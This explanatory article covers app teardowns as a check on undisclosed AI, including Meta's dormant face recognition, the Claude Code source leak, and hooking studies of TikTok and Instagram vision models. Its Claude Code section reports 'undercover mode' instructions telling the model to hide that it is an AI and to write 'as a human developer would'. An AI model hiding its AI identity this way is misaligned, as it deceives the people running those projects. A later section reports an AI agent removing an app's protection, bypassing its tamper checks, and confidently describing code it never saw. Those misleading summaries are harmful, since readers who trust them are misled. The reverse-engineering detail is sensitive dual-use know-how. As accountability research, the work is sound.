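# App teardowns and reverse engineering as a check on undisclosed AI capabilities

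## What a released app can reveal about AI

A teardown means taking apart a released app to learn what it contains, including features the company has not yet switched on. Many apps now include AI models or call them over a network, so a teardown can also show which AI a company has built or put to use without announcing it. Teardowns are therefore a possible check on deployment claims, which are a developer's statements about which models or features are in use, for whom, and with what safeguards and data handling.

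In June 2026, Wired magazine reported that Meta AI, the phone app for Meta's smart glasses, contained an unannounced face-recognition system. Users had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. According to Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026), core parts of the system, including three AI models, were in the app as early as January. The system was dormant code, meaning that it was present in the released app but not active for ordinary users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, confirmed the finding by static analysis, which means reading a program's code and files without running it. Meta answered that it was only exploring such features, then removed nearly all of the system in an update on 5 June, as EFF later reported.

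### Device and server

How much outsiders can learn about an app depends on where its code runs. Anyone who installs the app has a copy of the code that runs on the phone. As the security company Quarkslab points out, an analyst can run that copy on a modified or simulated phone, watch it, alter it and repeat a run as often as necessary, with no time limit. Outsiders can't do any of this with code that runs on the app company's servers. They see only the requests the app sends and the replies it receives.

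AI in consumer products first ran mostly on servers. *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes its move onto users' own phones and computers. When models ran only in the cloud, data had to leave the phone before a model could process it, so a promise to keep data on the device also meant that no AI would process it. An on-device model can process camera frames as they arrive without breaking that promise. The move has also made AI easier to inspect, because researchers now have the model and the code that feeds it.

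The largest models have stayed on servers. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) observes that app developers increasingly reach systems such as ChatGPT through the cloud. The app on the phone may then contain little more than a text box and an API endpoint, the network address where it sends requests to the model. A teardown can show that the app uses a language model, and sometimes whose, but it can show very little about how the model behaves and cannot settle which version answers a given request.

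### Inside an Android package

An Android app reaches a phone as an APK, a package file that holds the app's code, resources and sometimes AI models. An APK is a ZIP archive with a standard set of folders and files. *Reduce your app size*, in Google's Android Developers documentation, describes this structure, and *Application fundamentals*, in the same documentation, describes the manifest.

| Part of the APK | What it holds | What it can show about AI |
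|---|---|---|
| `classes.dex`, often several files | The app's main code in compiled form | Calls to AI libraries, and the code that passes data to a model |
| `lib/` | Native libraries, compiled for a particular type of processor | Software that executes models, and addresses of AI services |
| `assets/` | Files that the app loads as it runs | On-device models and their lists of labels |
| `res/` and `resources.arsc` | Images, screen layouts and the text that users read | Menus, consent dialogs and disclaimers for unreleased features |
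| `AndroidManifest.xml` | A list of the app's components, permissions and hardware needs | Whether the app can use the camera, and which screens the system can open |
| `META-INF/` | Signature files | Whether the package is the company's own release |

Programmers write Android apps in languages such as Kotlin and Java, and a compiler turns their code into compact instructions for the phone. Decompiling partly reverses this. Liu and colleagues' tool for finding AI in Android apps converts the compiled code into a readable intermediate form and collects the names of its packages and functions. A package name such as `com.google.mlkit.vision.objects` identifies Google's toolkit for detecting objects in images. The tool also extracts the addresses to which the app sends requests from native libraries. The address of OpenAI's API is good evidence that the app can call an OpenAI model, even if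 the company behind the app has never mentioned one.

Reverse engineering an app does not recover all of its original code. Many companies obfuscate their code, for example by replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones. According to Y-Security's *0x05c Reverse Engineering and Tampering*, work on deliberately obfuscated code can take a long time and yield little. Analysts can also reverse engineer native code, but the process is not automatic and requires knowledge of the code's low-level details.

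An APK also may not contain everything an app runs on a phone. Google Play builds packages to fit the device that requests them, so two researchers with different phones may hold different files. For apps in its bundle format, the store caps the compressed download at 200 MB, and developers who need more room have to use separate delivery systems, so a large model may arrive after installation. In a similar case on desktop computers, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported in 2026 that Google's Chrome browser downloads a 4 GB file without asking, to run Google's on-device language model, Gemini Nano. Examining only the installer would not have revealed the file, which Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes finding in a folder that macOS normally hides.

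The package may also lack the setting of a feature flag, which is a switch that decides whether a piece of code is active. The company's servers often control this switch, so the company can turn a feature on for some users and leave it off for others without changing the app.

### Five kinds of undisclosed AI

*Appification in the Age of AI* (van der Vlist and Weltevrede, 2026) describes AI as an increasingly invisible foundation of everyday apps, one that users may not recognise or choose. Companies have disclosed much of this AI in announcements or policies that few people read. Undisclosed AI is a narrower category, with five kinds: dormant features, models that already run without notice, undisclosed data flows, substituted models, and hidden routing between models.

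Teardowns in the technology press usually report dormant features. In a test version of Google's Phone app, a reporter found the title "AI Replies", a dialog asking whether to turn the feature on, and a disclaimer that AI had generated the information. Several of the labels contained "llm", short for large language model. 9to5Google's *Pixel Phone app working on contextual ‘AI Replies’ in Call Screen* describes a coming feature that would suggest answers during a call, and presumes that Gemini Nano would power it. The text strings are good evidence for the feature, but they do not name the model, so the link to Gemini Nano is a guess. The outlet also cautions that Google may never ship what a teardown finds.

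Models that already run without notice are harder to find, because they may not change anything on the screen. The academics writing in Communications of the ACM found two. TikTok's app estimated age and gender from camera frames whenever a face was in view. Instagram's app scored an image against more than 500 concepts as soon as a user selected it for a Reel (a short video), even if the user never posted it. In *Impressively Scary* (2025), researchers showed 21 users what these models produced. None had known that the apps could do this. Eight later reported using the apps less, so the undisclosed information was relevant to their choices.

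An app can have an undisclosed data flow without using an on-device model. In 2022 the same academics found that Cisco's Webex, a videoconferencing program, extracted audio measurements from a call while the user was muted. Cisco stopped this after the academics reported it.

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one advertised or billed. It happens on the server, so the app's code may look the same before and after. In a related but milder case reported by VentureBeat, Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. A developer discovered this from the app's traffic.

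Hidden routing also happens on the server. The advertised model is real and answers most messages, but the service passes some to another model, depending on what the user writes. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed such a system for sensitive and emotional topics a day after a user published evidence of it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch can last for a single message, so a tester who sends only harmless prompts could miss it.

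### The ladder of evidence

A report about AI code in a released app can make five separate claims, from weakest to strongest: the code is present, it works when invoked, it runs in ordinary use, its output leaves the device, and the company uses that output for a given purpose. Evidence for one claim does not establish the stronger ones.

A researcher needs the package and static analysis to show that code is present. This is the easiest claim for others to check, since anyone with the same version can look for the same code. Researchers can also compare two versions, using a tool offered on Google's Android Developers site, to see when a feature arrived or disappeared. However, the presence of code is weak evidence that the company intends to use it. An app's libraries can contain unused material, and code may remain from an experiment the company abandoned. The manifest offers a partial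 test, because Android cannot start a screen or background service that the manifest does not list.

Analysts can test whether the code works through dynamic analysis, which means running a program under observation to see which functions execute and with what data. They may have to trigger the code themselves by changing a flag or calling the model directly. In Meta's case, a researcher connected a phone in debug mode and manually added a face to the app's database, and the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. This shows that the code worked, but not that any customer's glasses had detected a face this way.

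To learn whether an app uses AI in ordinary use, a researcher must run it without forcing any of its code to execute. The academics who studied TikTok and Instagram built a modified operating system that recorded what each app did, then used the apps as any user would and looked for signs of AI at work. The results of such a test hold only for the version, account and country tested. A company that controls features with flags may run a model for some users and not others, so a researcher with a handful of phones may miss it.

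To show that a model's output leaves the device, a researcher has to follow it from the model to the network. One tool for this is an intercepting proxy, a program placed between an app and the internet that decrypts and records the user's own traffic. TikTok's app wrote its age and gender estimates to an encrypted file, and the academics found no evidence that the data went further. How strongly this null finding suggests that the estimates stayed on the device, if at all, depends on how long they watched, how much of the traffic they could decrypt, and whether they would have recognised the estimates in another form.

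None of these methods can establish the company's purpose, because the decision to use the output is made on its servers or in its offices. TikTok's model gave babies and toddlers an average age of 13, which is also the minimum age for an account. The academics conclude that children could easily get past the model if TikTok used it to verify age, but they could not tell what the estimates were for. Evidence of purpose has to come from internal documents, employees, regulators with the power to demand records, or the company's own admission. In the case of Meta's glasses, internal documents that The New York Times had reported on in February 2026 described a plan for face recognition, which established an intention that the code alone could only suggest.

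Companies and their critics often argue about different claims. Meta's spokesperson said that "nothing has shipped to consumers". This was wrong about the code, because the models were already on users' phones, but it fits the evidence if it referred to a working feature. Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* cites a security researcher who found no part of the system running or sending biometric data to Meta. EFF called the same code "present and active, though not yet exposed to consumers". If the researcher was right, "active" can mean only that the code worked when someone invoked it.

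The ladder fits AI that ships to the device. When a model runs on a server, outsiders have no code to read, so they begin with requests and replies. They may find a model's name in the traffic or a pattern in the answers that points to one model over another. Either can be strong evidence, even without a teardown.

### Who takes apps apart

Hobbyists are often the fastest to inspect a released app. One developer found Kimi's name in Cursor's traffic within hours of the launch and announced it on the social network X. Hobbyists like this look for unreleased features or want to know what they are paying for. They publish their findings without waiting for review, and others may have only a screenshot to judge them by.

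Trade reporters use much the same methods to find news of upcoming products. 9to5Google runs a regular series of teardowns, and its reporters try to switch on features that seem nearly finished, which can give better evidence that a feature works than finding it in the app's code. They have less reason to pursue a model that will never appear as a product, such as a classifier that runs in the background of a camera screen.

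Security researchers look for vulnerabilities and data leaks. They use decompilers, debuggers and programs that alter an app's behaviour as it runs, and they are more used to obfuscation and native code than academics are. Academics use the same tools for broader questions that take longer to answer, such as how common AI is across thousands of apps, or whether a hidden model makes more errors for some groups of people than for others. The work on TikTok and Instagram took about two years. When the academics checked Instagram again after publishing, a new model with more than 1,500 concepts had replaced the one with about 500, so part of their description was already out of date.

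Civil-society laboratories such as EFF's Threat Lab investigate apps out of concern for people's rights. They can check a press report within days and explain to the public what it means. EFF also used the Meta case to argue for privacy laws that let individuals sue. That advocacy is a reason to separate its technical findings from its predictions about what Meta will do next. Anyone who had kept a copy of the app from before 5 June could repeat the analysis, so the technical finding did not depend on EFF's word.

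## Reading an app's code for AI features

Static analysis of an Android app usually has five steps: obtain the package, unpack it, decompile the code, search the result for signs of AI, and compare it with other versions. The researcher can miss something at each step, so a search that finds nothing may only mean that the AI was in a part they never saw.

### From package to findings

Researchers can copy an app's package from their own phone with Android's debugging tools, or download it from an archive such as AndroZoo, which serves academic research and held more than 23 million apps when Liu and colleagues used it. They need to record the version number and keep the file, because the company may replace that version within days. Deccan Chronicle's *ChatGPT May Soon Read Contacts, Make Calls And Control Music on Android* (2026), for example, says the relevant text appeared in version 1.2026.328,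 so anyone with that version can look for it.

Unpacking an APK takes seconds, but the app may download some of its parts only after installation. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why some apps that advertised AI on Google Play had no detectable AI in their packages. Researchers can reduce this problem by installing the app, using the advertised features and copying any files it downloads.

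A decompiler such as Jadx turns the compiled code into something close to the original Java. This works for apps written in Java or Kotlin, but *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that many apps keep their logic elsewhere. React Native, a framework for building one app for several platforms, stores the logic as JavaScript, while Flutter, a similar framework, compiles it into a native library. A Java decompiler shows little of either, and React Native alone appears in 14 of the top 100 apps on Google Play. Some companies also pack their apps, which means encrypting the code and adding a small program that decrypts it at launch. Until the app runs, static tools can read only that small program.

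Analysts search an app for text strings, library names, web addresses and model files. Text strings are often the best evidence of a feature's purpose, because the company wrote many of them for users. Model files have endings such as `.tflite`, the format of Google's TensorFlow Lite, and show that the app can run a model on the phone. Library and function names are by far the most common trace. In one set of 3,819 apps, Liu and colleagues counted 11,081 AI components, of which 10,285 were libraries or functions, 644 were model files and 120 were web requests.

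The last step, comparing versions, works for models as well as code. Researchers can compare the checksums of two model files, short numbers derived from the files' contents, to learn whether a company has replaced a model and kept the same file name.

Finding an AI library in an app can also cause a false alarm, because the app may not use it. In 2022 journalists found face-detection code in LeaveHomeSafe, the app that Hong Kong's government used for Covid-19 check-ins at restaurants and other premises. Officials said the app included the code by mistake and did not use it. Such mistakes are plausible because developers often add a large library to get one function, such as scanning a QR code, and the rest comes with it.

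Static analysis can partly test this kind of explanation. Researchers can look for a path from the app's own code to the face detector. If they find none, the explanation is probably true, although obfuscation or code downloaded later could hide a path. If they find one, the explanation may still be true because, as Wu and colleagues note, static analysis covers every route the program could take and so produces false positives.

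### Searching thousands of apps

Researchers have automated these searches to measure how common AI is in apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), an early survey, used a tool called ModelXRay to analyze 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. The tool searches native libraries for the names of known machine-learning frameworks, then looks for model files by name, folder and size.

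ModelXRay also checks whether each model is encrypted by measuring the file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are. If pᵢ is the share of bytes with the value i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over the 256 values a byte can take. H is 0 when every byte is the same and 8 when all values are equally common. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The tool uses a threshold of 7.99 for encryption, after ruling out compressed files, which also score high.

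ModelXRay found on-device models in 1,468 apps, about 3% of the total. In 602 of these (41%), the developers had not encrypted the models, so anyone could copy them from the package. Encryption meant to stop theft also hinders researchers who want to know what a model does. There has been much work on such protection since. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences for on-device AI address intellectual property theft.

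The survey probably undercounted apps that use machine learning. In a test that included 219 apps known to use it, ModelXRay missed 30, or about 14%. Sun and colleagues give the rate as 6.8%, but they appear to have divided the 30 misses by all 438 apps in the test, half of which had no machine learning. The missed apps used frameworks that were not on ModelXRay's keyword list. Keyword searches can miss a company's own framework for the same reason, and they did miss TikTok's models.

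*An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2022) covered many more apps than the earlier survey and included those that use AI services in the cloud. Its tool, AI Discriminator, took two months on a server to search 7,259,232 apps from AndroZoo and identified 56,682 AI apps, or less than 1%. The earlier survey drew mainly on trending, new and recently updated apps, so the lower share does not show that AI had become rarer. AI Discriminator relied on fixed rules, so it could find only the kinds of AI that its designers had thought to look for.

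Liu and colleagues designed LLMAID (2025) to overcome this limit by using a language model to interpret names that no rule covers. It works in four stages:

1. LLMAID extracts the names of packages, functions, files and web requests from the app.
2. It compares them with a store of names it has already analysed, discards those known to have nothing to do with AI, and reuses its earlier results for known AI components.
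3. It asks a language model what each remaining name probably does, and then whether that counts as AI.
4. The language model writes a summary of the app's AI functions.

The language model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, but it could identify `nlp.WordPieceModelPB` as a tool for splitting text into pieces that a model can process.

The researchers tested LLMAID on 4,201 apps in two groups. Its precision, the share of reported AI components that were AI, was 98% in one group and 97% in the other. Its recall, the share of AI components it found, was 93% and 91%. In the larger group, LLMAID classified 1,366 apps as using AI and AI Discriminator classified 603. Liu and colleagues describe this as 242% more, but the increase calculated from their counts is 127%. The researchers checked 86 of the apps that only LLMAID had flagged and found that 83 did contain AI.

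These figures are weak evidence of how well LLMAID would find AI that a company has not disclosed. The smaller group of 382 apps came from those that AI Discriminator had already identified. For the larger group, the researchers chose apps whose Google Play descriptions indicated AI. A company that wants to hide an AI feature would leave it out of the description and might also give its code uninformative names. Recall was also measured only on the components that LLMAID had extracted, since those were what the human annotators judged, so AI that left no trace in them could not count as a miss.

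LLMAID found no AI in 2,453 (64%) of the larger group of 3,819 apps, although all of their descriptions suggested it. Some descriptions may have been exaggerated, but other apps probably ran their AI on a server or downloaded it after installation. Finding no AI in the code of an app that doesn't advertise it is therefore weak evidence that the app has none.

### The Claude Code source map

On 31 March 2026, anyone could download the original source code of Claude Code, a coding agent from the frontier developer Anthropic, and read it without decompiling it. Anthropic had published version 2.1.88 on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Companies usually minify JavaScript before release, which removes comments and shortens names. A source map is a debugging file that links the minified code back to the original. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source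 Map File* (2026) explains that the package included a source map, which pointed to an archive of the original code on the company's cloud storage.

The security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the find on X. The archive contained about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files, and copies spread widely despite Anthropic's takedown notices. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

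This disclosure was accidental, so it does not show what decompilation can achieve, but static analysis could already have revealed much of the same information. InfoQ says that every release had contained the minified code, and cites a commenter who noted that Claude Code's prompts were readable as plain text in the program. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that outside developers had already reverse-engineered the tool. The leak added the original names, comments and file structure, which made the code much easier to understand.

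The code included dozens of feature flags for capabilities that, according to Axios, seemed fully built but had not shipped. The best known was KAIROS, a disabled mode in which Claude Code would work as an autonomous agent in the background and organise its memory while the user was idle. In *I Read the Leaked Claude Code Source*, the developer Kevin counted more than 150 references to KAIROS and concluded that it was an entire subsystem. Techzine wrote at the time that KAIROS did not yet exist. Both accounts can be correct if Techzine meant that KAIROS was not yet a product people could use. The leak did not establish that the KAIROS code worked.

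Other parts of the code concerned the models and held details that users would not have learned from the screen. *Claude Code Source Leak*, published by Kilo, which makes a competing tool, reports that the files linked internal codenames to Claude versions and included test results in which one version did worse than another on an evaluation of false claims. It also describes a mechanism that inserts fake tools into the model's instructions to spoil the data of anyone who records the traffic to train a rival model.

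"Undercover mode", a set of instructions for when Claude Code contributes to public software projects, caused the most argument. InfoQ reports that it forbids the model from disclosing that it is an AI or naming Anthropic's codenames, Slack channels or unreleased versions.

Critics concluded that Anthropic was hiding AI authorship from the people who run these projects. One critic on the programmers' forum Hacker News quoted instructions that forbid "any mention that you are an AI" and any line crediting Claude as co-author. According to Kilo, critics also pointed to an instruction to describe code changes "as a human developer would".

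Others thought the mode's purpose was to protect internal information. Another commenter on Hacker News argued that ordinary users have no unreleased model names to leak and can already turn off the co-author line in the settings. According to a third comment there, the mode operates only in versions built for Anthropic's own employees. If so, it does not disguise the work of Claude Code's customers.

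The code partly supports both readings. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, an analysis on a developer's blog, describes a separate safeguard that already replaced unrecognised model names with a public one in the co-author line. Anthropic therefore did not need to remove the whole line to keep a codename out of it, and removing it also hid Claude's involvement when employees contributed to public projects. The code cannot show whether Anthropic wanted this concealment or accepted it as a side effect of protecting its secrets.

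### How often dormant features ship

Press reports about teardowns usually present dormant code as a sign of a coming release, and at least one such prediction about ChatGPT's app came true. In November 2025 Tibor Blaho, an engineer who looks for unreleased features in AI products, found references to an "ads feature" and a "search ads carousel" in a test version of the Android app. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and began in February. Outsiders had several weeks' notice from the code, but the ads were not hard to predict because OpenAI's executives had already discussed advertising in public.

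Other teardowns of the app are harder to judge for accuracy. TNW's *Hidden code in ChatGPT’s Android app* describes an option to export stickers to WhatsApp that was not yet live. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, found signs that ChatGPT could soon make calls, send texts, control media and view what is on the user's screen. They published on 27 November, so it is too early to know whether they were right. Even if the prediction fails, early notice of this kind is useful because it gives outsiders time to ask what permissions and safeguards will apply, before an AI system can read people's screens.

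A few correct predictions do not show how reliable teardowns are in general, because reporters tend to choose features that look nearly finished and people remember the predictions that came true. A fair test would list every dormant feature in a set of app versions and count how many had shipped a year later.

The Claude Code leak comes closer to such a test, because it exposed all the flags in one version at once, 44 by Kilo's count. Axios reported that one of the capabilities, controlling Claude Code from a phone or another browser, had already launched when the leak happened. Another, Ultraplan, lets users hand the planning of a complex task to a cloud session. Anthropic's *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026) records that it was available as a research preview by the following week. Reliable Data Engineering's blog post *Claude Code’s /ultraplan Is the Feature That Was Hiding in 512,000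 Lines* found that the released feature had the same design as the leaked one. KAIROS was still unreleased at that point.

Whether Anthropic released KAIROS depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic later announced Dreaming, a scheduled process that runs between an agent's sessions and resembles the memory function in KAIROS. In October 2026 it opened a research preview of Claude Duet, which Anthropic's *Release notes* describe as an app where Claude works as a proactive agent. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide published in November, explains how to build agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act. All three resemble the idea of KAIROS, but they may not share its code. The leak showed the direction of Anthropic's work well but was a poor guide to the eventual names, dates and products.

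Publishing a finding can also change what the company does. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Secret Roadmap of Claude Code* judged on the day of the leak that most of the features were final, but warned that Anthropic might change its schedule in response. Meta removed its face-recognition code after the press reported it, so nobody can tell whether the feature would otherwise have launched. Counting such cases as failed predictions would make teardowns look less accurate than they are.

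### AI-assisted decompilation

The need for skilled labour used to limit how many apps anyone could read closely, but in 2026 AI agents can do much of this work. *Reunderstanding the Power of AI Through Reverse Engineering*, a developer's blog post from April, describes giving several Android apps to Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor. The prompt was little more than the location of the package and an instruction to restore the original code. Most apps took about 30 minutes and cost less than $5 each. One game cost about $27 when the developer used Claude Code instead of Cursor. Based on the amount of text the model processed, the developer guesses that $30 is a fairer average.

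The developer claims to know only a little about reverse engineering, and nothing that helps with native code. Claude still removed the commercial protection from an app with security comparable to a bank's, and bypassed its checks for modified phones and analysis tools. In one game, the agent tried several standard ways to decrypt the program files, but all failed. It then noticed that many of the files began with the same six bytes, repeated many times. It guessed that the original files began with a row of hyphens, as programmers' comments often do, and used this to work out the key and recover the source code.

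The agent did not succeed every time. It spent a day on a game with two layers of encryption and could not remove the protection, although it recovered the main game logic from other files.

A more serious problem for teardowns is that the agent can write a convincing account of code it has not seen. Sometimes it recovered only the names of functions, without the instructions inside them, and could then guess from the names how the program worked. In a search for undisclosed AI, a function with "face" in its name might lead the agent to confidently describe a face-recognition system that does not exist. The developer's solution was to ask for the code of a specific function before believing the summary. Published findings should likewise give the version, the file and the relevant code, so that others can check them without relying on the AI.

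Academic work on these methods is at an earlier stage. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) calls language models a promising way to recognise obfuscated code. Wu and colleagues consider combining the models' reasoning with the precision of conventional tools an open problem.

The developer's examples were mostly games, but the same skills apply to finding the code that calls an AI model, decrypting the model file and following the output. At $30 per version, examining 100 apps every week for a year would cost about $156,000. A civil-society group or a regulator could afford that, though it would also have to pay people to verify what the agents report.

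## Running hidden models to see what they do

Finding a model in an app's package shows only that the app could run it. To learn when the model runs, what it produces and how often it is wrong, researchers have to observe the app as it runs. West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024), in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, did this for the vision models in TikTok and Instagram.

### How to watch a running app

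Android normally stops anyone, including the phone's owner, from looking inside a running app. Researchers get around this by rooting the phone, which means gaining administrator rights that the manufacturer withholds. On a Google Pixel, they unlock the phone, replace its startup software with an altered copy, and restart it. Because much of Android's code is public, they can also install a modified version that logs what each app does.

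Researchers interact with a model by hooking a function, which means attaching code that runs whenever the app calls that function. Frida, a free tool, adds hooks while the app is running. Suppose a function takes a photo and returns an estimated age. With a hook, a researcher can record each photo and estimate, or swap in a different photo and see how the estimate changes. The researcher can measure the model's accuracy, even without being able to read the model itself, by feeding the function thousands of photos of people whose ages are known.

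The hard part is finding the right function. In obfuscated Java code, a search for "face" may return nothing. Native code is harder still. A native library has to include the names of functions that outside code will call, but a function used only inside the library needs no searchable name. Native code can also jump to an address calculated at runtime, so an analyst who is only reading the file can't tell where it goes next.

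West and colleagues say keyword searches could not find TikTok's vision model because it combined all these problems. It ran on an in-house AI library from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and used a model format that ByteDance has not published. No Java code ran while the model was running.

Hooking every function would not work either, because most apps execute tens of thousands of functions a second and recording them all would overload the phone.

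### A method in three layers

In the first layer of their method, which they call detection, West and colleagues modified the Android Runtime, the part of the operating system that executes apps' code. Function calls pass through a few internal routines there, so altering two of these routines was enough to log the calls they wanted. For each call, they logged the function's name, its inputs, its result and the time.

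They then searched the log for words associated with machine learning, as earlier researchers had, and for results that looked like a model's output. Image classifiers often give their answers as probabilities, so a list of numbers between 0 and 1 is a useful clue. An app may disguise its function names but leave readable labels on its results. These results exist only while the app is running, so static analysis would usually miss them.

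The second layer reconstructs the model's pipeline, the chain of functions from its input to the place where the app saves or deletes its output. The researchers decompiled the Java code with Jadx and the native libraries with Ghidra. Where a native function jumped to a calculated address, they used Frida to record the destination, found the same position in the library file, and continued reading from there.

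They needed the whole chain to be sure what a result was based on. For example, an app might estimate someone's age from their face and the videos they watch, so testing it with photos alone would give misleading results.

The third layer is assessment, in which the researchers give the model test images and record its answers. If the app runs the model only after a user does something, they call the model's functions themselves. If the app runs it continuously on the camera's view, they can put pictures in front of the camera. Both methods keep the model inside the working app, so the researchers can test it under realistic conditions without copying it, which could have raised legal problems.

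### TikTok's estimates of age and gender

The researchers found messages in TikTok's log that contained a face count, the position of a face, an age and a value called "boy prob", which they took to be the probability that the face was male. The messages appeared whenever the camera was active, even with no filter selected.

The researchers traced these messages back to the camera. A native library for face filters prepares each frame and passes it to ByteDance's AI library, which runs the model. The filter library reads the result and sends it in a message to the app's Java code, which writes it to an encrypted file on the phone.

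The discovery depended on that message because the modified system logged Java functions and calls from Java to native code, but not calls from one native function to another. If TikTok had kept the result in native code, the log would probably have contained no sign of the model. When some of the same researchers studied the two apps again for *Impressively Scary*, their keyword search did not work for TikTok, and they reused the function name from the first study.

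To test the model, West and colleagues placed a Pixel 4 in front of a screen in a dark room and displayed photos for two weeks. The photos came from FairFace, a public dataset that labels each face with an age range, a sex and one of seven racial groups. They kept the results for 44,903 photos in which TikTok detected exactly one face.

For children aged 0 to 2, the model's median age estimate was 13, so at least half of the estimates were 13 or higher. The median was also too high for the other young age groups and came into the correct range only at around age 40. Among younger people, the estimates were more accurate for Asian faces than for others, but the differences between racial groups shrank with age.

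The estimates of sex were also poor for children, which is less surprising because young boys and girls look alike. Among racial groups, the model was least certain about Black people. With so many photos, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the researchers ran simulations to check whether smaller groups would have been enough to detect each effect. Smaller groups would not have been enough for the sex scores of people in their twenties, and the researchers did not draw a firm conclusion about that age group.

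The researchers tested the model on photos displayed on a screen rather than on live faces, which may have added some error. But they displayed the photos of toddlers and middle-aged adults in the same way, so the screen is unlikely to explain why the model did so much worse on toddlers.

The researchers could not tell what TikTok does with the estimates, so it is unclear how much the errors matter. TikTok's chief executive had said the company would try to match the age a user gave with the videos they posted, but a company could equally use a rough age estimate to adjust a face filter.

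TikTok had also disclosed part of this in its privacy policy, which said that it might infer users' age and gender from information that included the photos and videos they created or uploaded. Even a careful reader would probably not have learned from the policy that a model was analysing the camera's view before the user had recorded anything. *Impressively Scary* examined both companies' policies and could not confidently connect the terms to either model.

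### Instagram's 512 concepts

Instagram's model was easier to find. The app used PyTorch, a public AI library, and called it from Java code, so the call appeared in the log under a recognisable name. The model ran when the user selected a photo for a Reel or recorded one with the camera. The app reduced the image to 224 by 224 pixels, and the model gave it a score from 0 to 1 for each of 512 concepts. The app then kept the ten highest scores for further processing.

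Many of the concepts are harmless, such as "bagel" and "giraffe". Others could reveal something personal, such as "menorah", "crucifix", "wheel chair" and "smoking". The list also includes "blurry", "nudity" and "violence". The concepts do not reveal the model's purpose, because a company could use them to recommend videos, choose advertisements, judge photo quality or find banned content.

West and colleagues first checked that the scores measured the concepts they were named after. They matched 87 concepts to labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and found that images containing an object scored higher for it than images without it.

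They then generated 28,919 pairs of a synthetic face and a concept, covering eight groups defined by race and sex. Synthetic faces let them vary features such as glasses and hairstyles, for which existing datasets had no suitable labels. They checked about 89% of the images by hand and used only those for the main comparison.

The table gives some results as AUC, the chance that the model scores an image with the feature higher than one without it. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect model would score 100%.

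| Concept | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 82% (Indian women) | 96% (white men) |
| Eyeglasses | 78% (Asian women) | 94% (white men) |
| Long hair | 65% (white women) | 83% (Black women) |
| Braiding | 15% (Indian women) | 84% (white men) |

The model's accuracy varied between groups, but no group had the lowest accuracy throughout. The figure for braiding in Indian women is far below 50%, so the model tended to give higher scores to the images without braids. That group had only 291 images for braiding, so a few unusual ones may have had a large effect.

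In a second test, the researchers looked for concepts that the model associated with a group of people for no good reason. They made the background of each synthetic face plain grey to rule out objects and places. Images of Asian women still scored highest for "great wall of china", and images of white men for "nudity".

This is good evidence that the model had learned to associate faces with unrelated concepts, but weaker evidence that users were affected. The researchers included any concept with an average score above 0.15 in at least one group, which is a low threshold, and the app kept only the ten highest scores for each image.

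All these results are for version 309.1.0.41.113 of the app, so they can't show whether the later model with more than 1,500 concepts has the same faults.

### Models that did not run, and outputs that did not leave

West and colleagues also found AI that they could not observe running. TikTok's filter library contained code for detecting beauty, facial expressions and animals, but the code never ran during their tests. When they forced the app to run code for loading more models, the models did not download. Instagram kept a database with columns for scores such as "smiling" and "food", and added a row whenever a new image appeared in the phone's gallery. Every score was zero, and the researchers saw no model calculating the scores.

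These may have been abandoned experiments or features that the companies had switched on for other users. The researchers' setup may also have changed how the apps behaved. Apps can detect rooted phones and tools such as Frida, then shut down or turn off some features. Both TikTok and Instagram seemed to run fewer functions when Frida was attached. The researchers used an ordinary version of Android as well as their modified one, but they warn that their approach might still miss features for this reason.

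The researchers write in Communications of the ACM that they found no evidence that TikTok's estimates left the phone, but they had followed the estimates only as far as the encrypted file. TikTok can presumably decrypt the file, so it could read the estimates later and send them with other data. To rule this out, a researcher would have to hook every function that reads the file and follow the contents from there, over a long period and on several accounts.

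Members of the same team had earlier discovered that Webex measured the audio of muted users, which shows why this is worth checking. They give it as an example of how a company can keep a promise not to upload raw data and still send its servers information derived from it. A stream of audio measurements is much smaller than a recording, and an age estimate is smaller than a photo, so neither would stand out in an app's traffic.

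### What users thought of the models

Researchers can also use a hook to show people what an app infers about them. For *Impressively Scary*, 21 adults in the United States tried the TikTok and Instagram models on a rooted phone in the summer of 2024 and saw the scores for their own faces and images.

Before the demonstration, the researchers asked participants at which of four points Instagram used AI: when a user opened a photo, edited it, applied a face filter or had posted it. Ten of the 21 participants thought Instagram used AI at all four points. Only one of the other eleven thought it did so when a user opened a photo, which was about when Instagram's model ran. Some participants believed they could tell when AI was running because it would slow the app down.

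TikTok's model disturbed participants because it ran without users requesting it. One recalled opening the TikTok camera while using the phone in the shower. Participants thought Instagram's approach was more consensual, since they had to choose an image first, but they disliked how much Instagram's model extracted from that image. Ten preferred TikTok's model and seven preferred Instagram's.

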